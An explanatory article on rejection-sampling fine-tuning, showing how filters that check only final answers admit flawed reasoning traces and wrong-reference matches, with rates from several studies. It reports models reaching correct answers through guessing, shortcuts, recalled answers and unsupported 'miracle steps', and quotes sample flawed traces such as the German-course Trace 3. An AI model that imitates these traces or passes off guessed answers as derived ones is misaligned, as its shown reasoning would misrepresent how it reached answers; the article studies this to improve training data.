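# Why training on answer-matched but imperfect reasoning traces can reinforce systematic errors in fine-tuned language models

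## What is training on answer-matched reasoning traces?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When given a maths problem, a current model usually writes out its working before its answer, and this working is called a reasoning trace. Training on answer-matched reasoning traces is a common way to make a model better at such problems. Developers have a model write many traces for each problem, keep those whose final answer matches a known reference answer, and train a model to write like them. In the basic form of the method, nobody checks the intermediate steps.

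The training itself is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a model that has already learnt from a very large body of general text and adjust its parameters further, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a set of example texts. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training minimises. For a single example it is

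$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the problem, θ denotes the model's parameters, and y is the target text, made up of the trace followed by the answer. The sum runs over every token of the trace, and tokens in a mistaken sentence get the same weight as tokens in a correct one.

Such training needs worked solutions, and good ones are scarce. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR* that paying people to write out reasoning is expensive, and that they can't do it for every interesting problem. A final answer costs much less to obtain, and a script can use it to grade any number of attempts at a problem. So a developer who has problems and answers but no worked solutions can have the model write the solutions, then sort them by whether they reach the correct answer.

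### The procedure on one problem

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the version of this method that most later work cites. It used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with 7,473 training items. In one problem from the paper, a German course starts with 8 students. Eight more become interested, but a quarter of those eight drop out within a day, and 2 more students leave in frustration. A rally then adds five times the current enrolment. Two people drop out over scheduling conflicts, 6 others join, half of the class leaves, and half of the remainder graduates. How many are still enrolled? The reference answer is 19.

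The procedure runs like this:

1. A model that has already had fine-tuning on the human-written solutions writes k traces for the problem. Yuan and colleagues used k = 100, with enough randomness in the sampling (a "temperature" of 0.7) for the traces to differ.
2. A script reads the final answer off the end of each trace.
3. The script compares that answer with 19 and throws out every trace that ends elsewhere. A trace that forgot the two scheduling conflicts, and did everything else right, would arrive at 19.5 and go.
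4. A second script recomputes the equations and throws out traces with faulty arithmetic. This is an extra, and plenty of later versions do without it.
5. A third script removes duplicates. It lists the equations in each trace and keeps one trace per distinct list. Where several traces share a list, it favours the one whose wording differs most from the others already selected.
6. The surviving traces join the human-written solutions, and the developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the whole set.

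Step 3 is the heart of it. For problem i with reference answer aᵢ and sampled traces rᵢ₁ to rᵢₖ, the rule is

$$\text{keep}(r_{ij}) = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{ans}(r_{ij}) = a_i\,]$$

which equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they do not. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, write the selection in essentially this form, though they draw 16 samples per question and train on only one of the traces that pass. A filter whose sole input is the final answer is an outcome filter. Combined with the SFT formula, it gives a whole trace weight 1 or weight 0, with nothing finer.

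For the German course, Yuan and colleagues print three traces that came through all of this. Their calculations run as follows.

| Event in the problem | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 join, a quarter of them drop out, 2 more leave | 16 − 2 − 2 = 12 | 16 − 4 = 12 | 16 − 4 − 2 = 10 |
| The rally adds five times the enrolment | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| 2 drop out over scheduling | 70 | 70 | (missing) |
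| 6 join | 76 | 76 | 66, then 66 + 10 = 76 |
| Half leave, half of the rest graduate | 38, then 19 | 38, then 19 | 38, then 19 |

Trace 1 reaches the answer through valid steps. Trace 2 takes a quarter of all sixteen students instead of the eight newcomers, which removes two people too many, but it also omits the two who left in frustration, so the errors happen to cancel. Trace 3 also takes a quarter of the wrong group, omits the scheduling conflicts, and then adds ten students who are not in the problem to reach the required 76.

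Every equation in the three traces is arithmetically correct, so the second script finds no errors. The equation lists differ, so the third script keeps all three traces. Trace 3 therefore becomes training data, although it makes the same omission as the imagined trace from step 3, plus two other mistakes. The imagined trace was discarded, even though the omission was its only mistake.

Removing duplicates can even increase the proportion of flawed traces. Suppose fifty sampled traces share the equations of Trace 1, and Traces 2 and 3 appear once each. Removing the duplicates raises the flawed proportion from 2 in 52 to 2 in 3. Sound solutions to a simple problem tend to resemble one another, while flawed solutions can reach 19 in many different ways.

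Yuan and colleagues present these traces as examples of useful variety, and judge the filtered traces to be of similar quality to human demonstrations. That judgement seems generous given Traces 2 and 3, but their method did raise accuracy on GSM8K test problems. LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 35.9% with ordinary SFT, 41.7% with RFT, and 49.3% when they pooled traces from several models. They attribute the gains to the number of distinct solution paths. The 7B model produced about 53 answer-matched traces per question, of which only about 5 were distinct. A 33-billion-parameter model, which had largely memorised the training solutions and produced fewer distinct paths, gained nothing from its own traces. Any account of the harm done by flawed traces has to be consistent with the gains from RFT.

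### STaR and its warnings

STaR (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", applied the same filter in a loop before the name RFT existed. Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale (their word for a trace) and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that led to the reference answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the resulting model to write the next round's rationales. They "assume that rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality" than the others. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to give answers without reasoning and 73.0% for a model thirty times its size.

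In this kind of loop, the model learns nothing from problems it always gets wrong. STaR addresses this with a step called rationalization, in which the model receives the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and writes a justification for it. STaR then removes the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". Adding this step raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%.

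Training on answer-matched traces can also encourage a model to reason backwards from the answer. In experiments where the training examples included some hints, the model apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right. Asked where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport and concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station". The dataset's stored answer is train station, so a filter that checks only the final answer accepts this trace even though its conclusion contradicts its argument.

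Bad rationales can also arise without hints. One question asked what a small dog would be barking up after a squirrel ran home. In its rationale, the model noted that squirrels are not small dogs, then gave the correct answer, a tree. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks where guessing often succeeds "yield many poor rationales", and they say that filtering out bad reasoning in these tasks is an open problem.

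Lucky guesses can make up a large share of the traces that pass the filter. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of its attempts and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. With five options, another 16% of attempts reach the right answer by luck, so 16 of every 36 kept traces, or 44%, are lucky. With yes-or-no questions, lucky guesses add 40% and make up two thirds of the kept traces. Drawing more samples produces more sound and lucky traces in the same proportion. Blind guessing is much less likely to succeed on questions with numerical answers, though the German course example shows that a correct number doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

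Zelikman and colleagues also warn about sampling with more randomness. They tried it as a substitute for rationalization and found that it made correct answers from incorrect reasoning substantially more likely. On addition problems, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 both produced worse models. A year later, Yuan and colleagues also sampled at 0.7 and saw gains. They started from a model already trained on human-written solutions and ran a single round instead of a loop, and either difference could explain the better result. The warning probably applies best to a weak model trained repeatedly on its own output.

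### Use in current training

In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) call the method "widely adopted" and describe it as a binary filter in which correctness alone determines what a model learns from. In their version, a teacher model writes 16 traces per problem and other models train on them. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B instead learns from its own traces. It writes solutions to the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and trains on those whose answers match the known outputs.

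Datasets of answer-matched traces have grown a good deal since 2023. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) released 7.5 million traces for about 347,000 problems from online maths forums, after removing every trace that failed to reach the reference answer. A second language model compared the answers, since the same answer can be written in many ways. Where a forum thread gave no answer, the reference was the majority vote among the model's own solutions. Later models also draw on such datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes its competition-maths problems mainly from *Nemotron-Math* and an earlier dataset, with new solutions from other models.

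The method also extends to tasks with no single reference answer. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls RFT a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions. For agents that repair software, the filter checks whether the finished code passes the project's tests instead of comparing it with a reference answer.

Fine-tuning on traces usually comes before reinforcement learning, in which a model produces solutions and receives rewards for them. Yu and colleagues describe this order as common, but *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, places RFT between two rounds of reinforcement learning. When an automatic check on the final answer determines the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward is the same 0-or-1 value that the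 RFT filter uses, so much of what is true of the filter also applies to RLVR.

Some developers do more than match answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours questions on which the kept traces agree with one another, as a guard against lucky guesses. This helps when lucky guesses are sporadic, but agreement still concerns only final answers, and a mistake that the model makes every time produces perfect agreement. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also reviews the reasoning, requiring it to be coherent, complete and useful. Together with its checks on structure and answers, this review left 1.31 million of 2.27 million candidate examples. A trace whose intermediate steps have passed some check is a verified trace, and how much the verification helps depends heavily on the check.

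### The four cases

A reference answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning in a trace can be sound or flawed. For a problem with exactly one right answer, an outcome filter treats these four combinations as follows.

| Reference answer | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | The filter keeps the trace |
| Right | Flawed | The filter keeps the trace only if it reaches the right answer anyway: a false positive |
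| Wrong | Sound | The filter discards the trace |
| Wrong | Flawed | The filter keeps the trace only if it reproduces the wrong answer: a wrong-reference match |

Flawed reasoning that ends in a correct answer is commonly called a "false positive". *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts these cases into types. Traces 2 and 3 of the German course example are both false positives. The ten extra students in Trace 3 are a spurious step, meaning an incorrect or irrelevant step in a trace that still ends in the matched answer. *FAPO* (2025) reports that false positives make up 20% to 40% of sampled solutions with correct answers across various models.

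No adjustment to an outcome filter can separate false positives from sound traces, because the filter's verdict depends only on the final answer. Trace 1 and Trace 3 both end in 19, so any outcome filter that accepts one also accepts the other. A stricter comparison or a larger k doesn't change this. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that outcome labels check only endpoints. To tell the traces apart, a developer needs some information about the steps.

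When the reference answer is wrong, the filter keeps only flawed traces, rather than the mixture of sound and flawed traces it keeps when the reference is right. A sound trace on a well-posed problem ends in the right answer, so the filter discards it for not matching the reference. Every trace that passes contains an error, misreads the problem, or gives a final answer that does not follow from the working.

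Suppose the answer key for the German course had omitted the two students who left in frustration, and so gave 22. The filter would then reject Trace 1, which ends in 19, and a trace that omits the same two students would enter the training set as a correct solution.

The argument assumes a well-posed problem. Billy could reasonably have been waiting at an airport or a train station, so a trace for that question can match a doubtful reference without containing a mistake. A wrong reference adds bad traces to the data only if at least one of the k samples reaches the same wrong answer. Otherwise, nothing passes the filter and the problem drops out of training. The number of wrong-reference matches in the data therefore depends on how often the model's mistakes coincide with those in the answer key.

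## How often does flawed reasoning reach the right answer?

When every reference answer is correct, any flawed trace that passes an outcome filter is a false positive, meaning it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The share of false positives depends mostly on how hard the problems are for the model. In one large set of hand-checked solutions from 2024, 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to school-level word problems were false positives, compared with about half for the hardest olympiad problems.

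### The kinds of flaw

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives the most detailed classification. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, wrote four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had reached correct answers. Four annotators with university training in mathematics then reviewed the solutions by hand and revised the list into six categories.

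| Kind | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | The model finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | The model sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and declares it even for every n |
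| Miracle steps | 21 | The model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which is right |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle of greatest area happens to be |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

In 73 of these 131 cases (the neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations and unverified assumptions), the main fault is a missing justification. The model's claim may well be true, as it is when the model says that n² + n is even for every n. Students short of time in a competition also skip justifications, and some teachers would accept that. The other 58 cases are worse because the trace contains something false or a line that doesn't follow from anything before it. The ten extra students in Trace 3 of the German course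 problem would probably count as a miracle step.

A model can sometimes seriously misunderstand a problem and still answer correctly because of the problem's structure. In one problem, a move consists of a reflection, a shift and another reflection. A point goes through this move six times, and the task is to find where it started. The model mistook each part for a whole move, so it undid only six parts, or two full moves. Its answer was still right because doing this move twice returns any point to where it was, so undoing two moves gives the same position as undoing six.

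Similar mistakes also occur in solutions that fail. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, classified the errors Llama-3.3-70B made on 583 competition problems it got wrong. The most frequent error, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem without satisfying its preconditions or mishandling its conclusion. This resembles the largest class of false positives. An outcome filter removes this mistake when it changes the answer and keeps it when it doesn't, so in the filtered data, applying a theorem without checking its preconditions always appears to work. Miscalculations, which accounted for 61 of the failures, have no class of their own among the false positives, presumably because they nearly always change the answer.

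To find out where the right answer comes from in a miracle step, if not from the working, the researchers had the model give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive. These rates are too high to be explained by blind guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American invitational mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

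The paper's preferred explanation is that the model saw many of these problems with their answers during its original training, and gives the memorised answer when a derivation breaks down. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational, and some of its examples suggest informed estimation rather than recall. For a problem whose answer is 540, the candidates included 480, 600, 900 and 1,080. Under either explanation, the model can reach the right answer without a valid derivation, and an outcome filter will accept the result.

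### Rates from step-by-step checks

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solve problems from four collections. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. They checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from GSM8K and 500 from each of the other three collections.

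In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, human annotators labeled 859 solutions with correct answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B that differ in their reinforcement learning. They judged 304 of them (35%) to be false positives, in line with the 20% to 40% that *FAPO* reported.

| Problems | Zheng and colleagues | *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* |
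|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.5% | – |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 18.8% | 14% |
| AMC 2023 (American school competition) | – | 45% |
| AIME 2024 (its harder follow-up) | – | 41% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad level) | 32.2% | 53% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | – |

The share of flawed solutions rises steeply with difficulty in both columns. AMC and AIME are out of order by difficulty, but the AIME figure comes from only 71 solutions, so the difference means little. In *ProcessBench* the pattern held for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest.

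The true rates in *ProcessBench* may be somewhat higher than the table suggests. A solution stayed in the dataset only if three of at most five experts agreed on it, and about 30% were discarded. Experts had more trouble agreeing on solutions with errors than on error-free ones, as shown by the larger number of experts needed, so flawed solutions were probably discarded more often.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and had people check 200 correct-answer solutions from each version. They counted a solution as flawed if it had a "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. In the version trained on human-written solutions, 11.4% of the correct-answer solutions were flawed.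 The rate was 19.8% in a version that started with five worked examples and then learned from its own answer-matched traces, as in STaR. The two versions gave wrong final answers at similar rates, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems respectively.

That comparison suggests answer-matched training can produce more flawed reasoning at the same score, but the evidence is noisy. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough, and this range overlaps with the other version's. When the researchers started from worked examples alone, they threw away the traces from earlier rounds because they didn't want the model to imitate the many errors in them. The lowest rates in the study, between 3% and 4%, all came from versions that used a second model to score the candidate solutions and pick the best.

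In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked solutions by hand and found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a lower false-positive rate on AIME problems than the much larger, general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors in reaching its correct answers.

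The studies also differ in how strictly they count errors. Wang and colleagues let their annotators overlook small errors that had no effect on the answer, although such errors are one of the six kinds in the table above. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. These choices could easily explain differences of ten points between studies, but not the rise from a few per cent to around half.

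The four leading models of 2025 made the same kinds of mistake. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gave each of them one attempt at 32 questions and had people check the reasoning behind the correct answers. False positives made up 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%). These are not general rates, because the researchers chose questions on which bad reasoning was already known to succeed. Qwen3-4B had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and all of those correct answers were false positives. On one geometry question, all the models overlooked that four points on a line could come in more than one order. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so brief that the annotators had trouble following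 some of them.

### Why hard problems yield more false positives

A short calculation in Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly, with sound reasoning, with probability a. When it doesn't, its solution still passes the filter with probability e. If the filter never rejects a truly correct solution, the total share that passes is a + (1 − a)e, and the flawed part of that share is

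$$\text{flawed share} = \frac{(1-a)\,e}{a+(1-a)\,e}$$

Suppose a model solves a hard problem with sound reasoning in 5% of samples (a = 0.05), and the filter passes 5% of flawed solutions (e = 0.05). Out of 1,000 samples, the filter keeps the 50 sound solutions and about 48 of the 950 flawed ones, so nearly half of the solutions it keeps are flawed. If the model solved the problem half the time, the same filter would keep 500 sound solutions and only 25 flawed ones.

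| Chance of a truly correct solution (a) | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 95% | 98% |

Drawing more samples doesn't change the expected flawed share for a single problem, but it adds problems to the training set that the model almost never gets right. Rao and colleagues estimate a for such a problem from its observed pass rate. If e is 0.05 and one solution in two passes, about 5% of the accepted solutions should be flawed. The estimated share rises to 16% at a pass rate of one in four, 37% at one in eight, and 79% at one in sixteen. It reaches 100% at one in twenty, the pass rate expected from a model with no ability to solve the problem. These are point estimates from very few samples and shouldn't be taken literally, but Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share also rises when they allow for the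 uncertainty in a.

Rao and colleagues then tested the prediction with human reviewers. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a program compared the answers with the reference answers. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail. Three mathematics PhDs re-examined 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

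| Attempts needed | Flawed, by human judgement | Flawed, by two model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% and 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% and 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% and 13% |

The false positives in these figures include somewhat more than correct answers with flawed reasoning. The written criteria, worded as instructions to the model judges, require a fail if the reasoning contains a material error, a contradiction, an unsupported claim or an unjustified jump, but also if the final conclusion is wrong, incomplete or ambiguous, or doesn't answer the question. They also require a fail if there is any doubt that the solution is fully reliable. Some of the 28% to 49% may therefore be solutions whose answers the program should have rejected.

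The figures also leave out problems the model solved on both of its first two attempts. Those are the easiest problems, and their traces would be mostly sound, so the flawed share of a whole training set would be lower.

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, although the step from 28% to 35% could be. But the shape of the rise doesn't fit the formula very well. To get 28% at a pass rate of one in two, e would have to be about 0.22. With that value, the formula predicts that nearly every accepted solution to the problems that took five to eight attempts would be flawed, but the human judges found flaws in only half. The most likely reason is that e varies considerably from problem to problem, whereas Rao and colleagues hold it constant for simplicity. The direction of the effect seems solid, but the formula predicts the exact rate in a dataset poorly.

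Model judges are not a dependable substitute for human judges. In this experiment, the flawed share they reported was between a quarter and a half of the share people reported. In the Qwen3-4B study, Gemini-2.5-Pro instead flagged too many solutions. It caught 295 of the 304 false positives that people had identified, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound.

The share of flawed traces also depends on how a developer balances the training set. Suppose half the problems have a = 0.5 and the other half a = 0.05, with e = 0.05 and 16 samples for each problem. If the developer keeps every trace that passes, about 12% of the training set is flawed, because the easy problems supply most of the traces. If the developer keeps one trace per problem, as Ji and colleagues did, the flawed share doubles to about 24%. Giving hard problems equal weight is a sensible aim,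 but their passing traces are the most likely to be flawed.

The same effect also distorts pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is accepted. Wang and colleagues found many more false positives in pass@k than in a score based on one selected solution per problem. When the Qwen3-4B model trained on outcomes generated 1,024 solutions per AIME problem, Gemini accepted at least one as sound on 26.7% of problems, about 31 percentage points below the score based on answers alone.

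### Guessable answers and weak tests

The other quantity in the formula, e, depends on the format of the task. Guessing uniformly among five options gives e = 0.2, and guessing on a yes-or-no question gives e = 0.5. The last two columns in the table of flawed shares use these values. On a yes-or-no question that the model can properly answer 5% of the time, nine out of ten accepted traces are flawed. If it can properly answer half the time, a third of accepted traces are still flawed.

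An open-ended answer can also be guessed if candidates are easy to generate and check. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such shortcuts in solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. Shortcuts appeared in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, but in only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, another very hard benchmark, in physics. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than the formulas PHYBench requires, though they treat this as a pattern and not a proven cause. In physics generally, models often asserted a formula they hadn't derived. The formula was usually wrong, so few of these shortcuts earned credit and e was low.

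For programming tasks, e is the chance that an incorrect program passes the tests. Suppose a program meant to recognise leap years is tested only on 2020, 2023 and 2024. If it checks only whether the year is divisible by four, it passes all three tests but wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. A few more test cases would reduce e to almost zero, but the test writer has to think of them. Wang and colleagues cite Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), who found that when the checks on programming tasks are flawed, true accuracy falls as a developer draws more samples, because false positives accumulate. A false positive is also more serious in code than in mathematics, because the accepted program itself is wrong.

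### Models from 2026

The most recent rates also come from Ren and colleagues, who collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and expert-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three models judged whether each solution replaced an essential step with a shortcut such as guessing, numerical search or generalising from a few cases. Among solutions with correct answers, GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak point of comparison, had the highest share with a shortcut, at 44.1%. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. The share was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a separate set of easy textbook problems, the panel found shortcuts in only 2.2% of all solutions.

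A shortcut in this sense isn't always flawed reasoning. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper classes this as a shortcut because the model skipped the intended derivation. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. A trace like this would be good training data, and counting it as a shortcut makes the rates overstate the share of unsound solutions.

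Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts in 300 expert-labelled solutions. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts had passed. Where real shortcuts are rare, false alarms can outnumber missed shortcuts, so the lower figures in the range could be too high and are best read as rough estimates.

Even so, the problem doesn't simply disappear in better models. A stronger model solves more problems properly, which lowers the flawed share, but its guesses are often more likely to be right, which raises it. If we count only correct, shortcut-free solutions as truly correct, the published scores imply an e of about 5% for GPT-4.1, 6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had the e of GPT-4.1, shortcuts would account for about 7% of its correct answers instead of 21%.

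The models don't seem able to properly solve most of the problems they guessed on. Ren and colleagues told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, instead of rising.

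## Which traces survive when the reference answer is wrong?

When the reference answer to a well-posed problem is wrong, only flawed traces can match it. If the key for the German course problem misprinted 19 as 91, hardly any trace would match it. Many more would match a key that gave 22 because its author overlooked two students, since a model can make the same mistake. Answer matching therefore keeps most random mistakes in the key out of the training data but lets in mistakes that the model shares with the key's author.

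### How many reference answers are wrong

People wrote the reference answers in GSM8K, while those in larger collections come from textbooks, exam papers and forum threads. A language model supplies the answers to synthetic problems, and often the same model wrote the questions. When no answer exists, developers can use the majority vote among a model's own solutions, as Du and colleagues did for some of the forum problems in *Nemotron-Math*.

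Audits of reference answers find three kinds of defect, each with a different effect on the training data. If the question is valid but the stored answer is wrong, every trace that passes the filter is flawed. If the question is ill-posed, for example because its conditions contradict each other, it has no right answer, and a trace passes by overlooking the flaw as the question's writer did. If the question has several valid answers but the key lists only one, the filter discards sound traces that reach the others, which wastes data but doesn't teach the model anything false.

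Hand-written school problems have few of these defects. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. The check started from disagreements between the stored answers and answers from OpenAI's o3 model, so it would have missed any mistake the two shared. The defect rate in the training set could also differ somewhat.

Reference answers are less reliable in large collections. NuminaMath has 860,000 problems, from elementary to competition level, and does not guarantee that its solutions are correct. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, therefore computed new answers. A 72-billion-parameter maths model solved the problems with the help of code, a second model scored the solutions, and answers with high scores became the new references for 452,000 problems. People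 checked 100 of the new answers and found about 85 correct, so the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, even after this cleaning. A majority vote among the original solutions and two models did worse.

In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check 2,000 model-written answers to valid synthetic questions. The annotators found 610 wrong answers. The error rate was 20% on simple questions modelled on GSM8K and 37% on harder questions modelled on the competition dataset MATH. Faulty logic accounted for 317 of the errors and miscalculation for 232. One of the three models that wrote the answers had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a careful developer should get lower error rates.

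Models also write faulty questions. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five models write 10,000 new questions from NuminaMath problems. Fewer than 30% of the raw questions from general-purpose models such as GPT-4o were faulty. The researchers then selected for suspicious questions, and experts found that 848 of 2,147 were faulty. Of these, 300 contained a contradiction, 171 an impossible condition such as a negative area, and 115 too little information. The other 262 had stray instructions or language errors, but a solver could probably still answer many of them.

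Zhu and Kang (2026) provide evidence on the third defect in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They took a published set of supposedly wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter model had given to problems from DeepScaleR, a maths training set. For 9.0% of the problems, the answer key lacked at least one valid answer. In other cases, a comparison script had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. In total, they removed 16.4% of the "wrong" answers because they were right. The error rate across all of DeepScaleR must be lower, since this set contained only problems on which the model and the key disagreed.

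Maths datasets may even contain fewer errors than those in many other fields. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them.

### What the filter keeps

Let r be the share of problems with a wrong reference. Where the reference is right, a sampled trace reaches it with probability p. Where the reference is wrong, a sampled trace reproduces it with probability q. If a developer draws the same number of samples for every problem and keeps every match, a random sample has a chance of (1 − r)p of matching a right reference and rq of matching a wrong one. The bad share of the kept traces is therefore

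$$\text{bad share} = \frac{rq}{(1-r)\,p + rq}$$

The same result is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that a reference is wrong are r to 1 − r, and filtering multiplies them by q/p. Filtering therefore greatly reduces the share of traces with wrong references when q is much smaller than p, but increases it when q is larger than p.

The numbers in these three cases are invented for illustration.

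| Illustration | r | p | q | Bad share of kept traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random mistakes in the key | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| Mistakes the model tends to share | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Shared mistakes on a hard problem set | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 56% |

In the first case, the filter cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.4%. In the second, it cuts the error rate by only about half. In the third, it raises the error rate. Out of 1,000 samples, 700 belong to problems with a right reference, and 70 of those match. The other 300 belong to problems with a wrong reference, and 90 of those match. The filter therefore keeps 160 traces, and 90 of them (56%) reproduce a wrong answer, although only 30% of the references were wrong.

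Traces with right answers can also be false positives, with flawed reasoning behind the answer. If half of the 70 traces with right answers are flawed, as in the hardest olympiad set that Zheng and colleagues checked, those 35 bring the total to 125 flawed traces out of the 160 kept, or 78%.

### The effect of heavy sampling

The 0.4% in the first case depends on keeping every matching trace, because the traces from correctly labelled problems then far outnumber the bad ones. Developers often keep only one trace per problem, or a handful. A problem with a wrong reference then enters the training set if at least one of its k samples reproduces that reference, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.02 and k = 100, the number of samples that Yuan and colleagues drew, the probability is 87%, so most of these problems enter the training set.

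When only one trace is kept per problem, the bad share in the first case is still 0.4% with a single sample, but it rises to 3% with 16 samples and nearly 9% with 100. With 100 samples, the filter removes hardly any of the original 10%.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to match every wrong reference, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that a tenth of the wrong references are shared mistakes with q = 0.2, and that the model never produces the rest. The average q is still 0.02, but a hundred samples now match only that tenth, and the bad share is about 1%. Real datasets probably lie between these extremes. In both cases, drawing more samples matches more wrong references, starting with those the model reproduces most readily.

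A developer could drop problems on which only one or two samples in a hundred match the reference answer. That would remove most accidental matches, along with many hard problems that the model rarely solves. It would not remove traces that reach a wrong reference answer through a mistake the model makes 30% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for reinforcement learning. They call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't.

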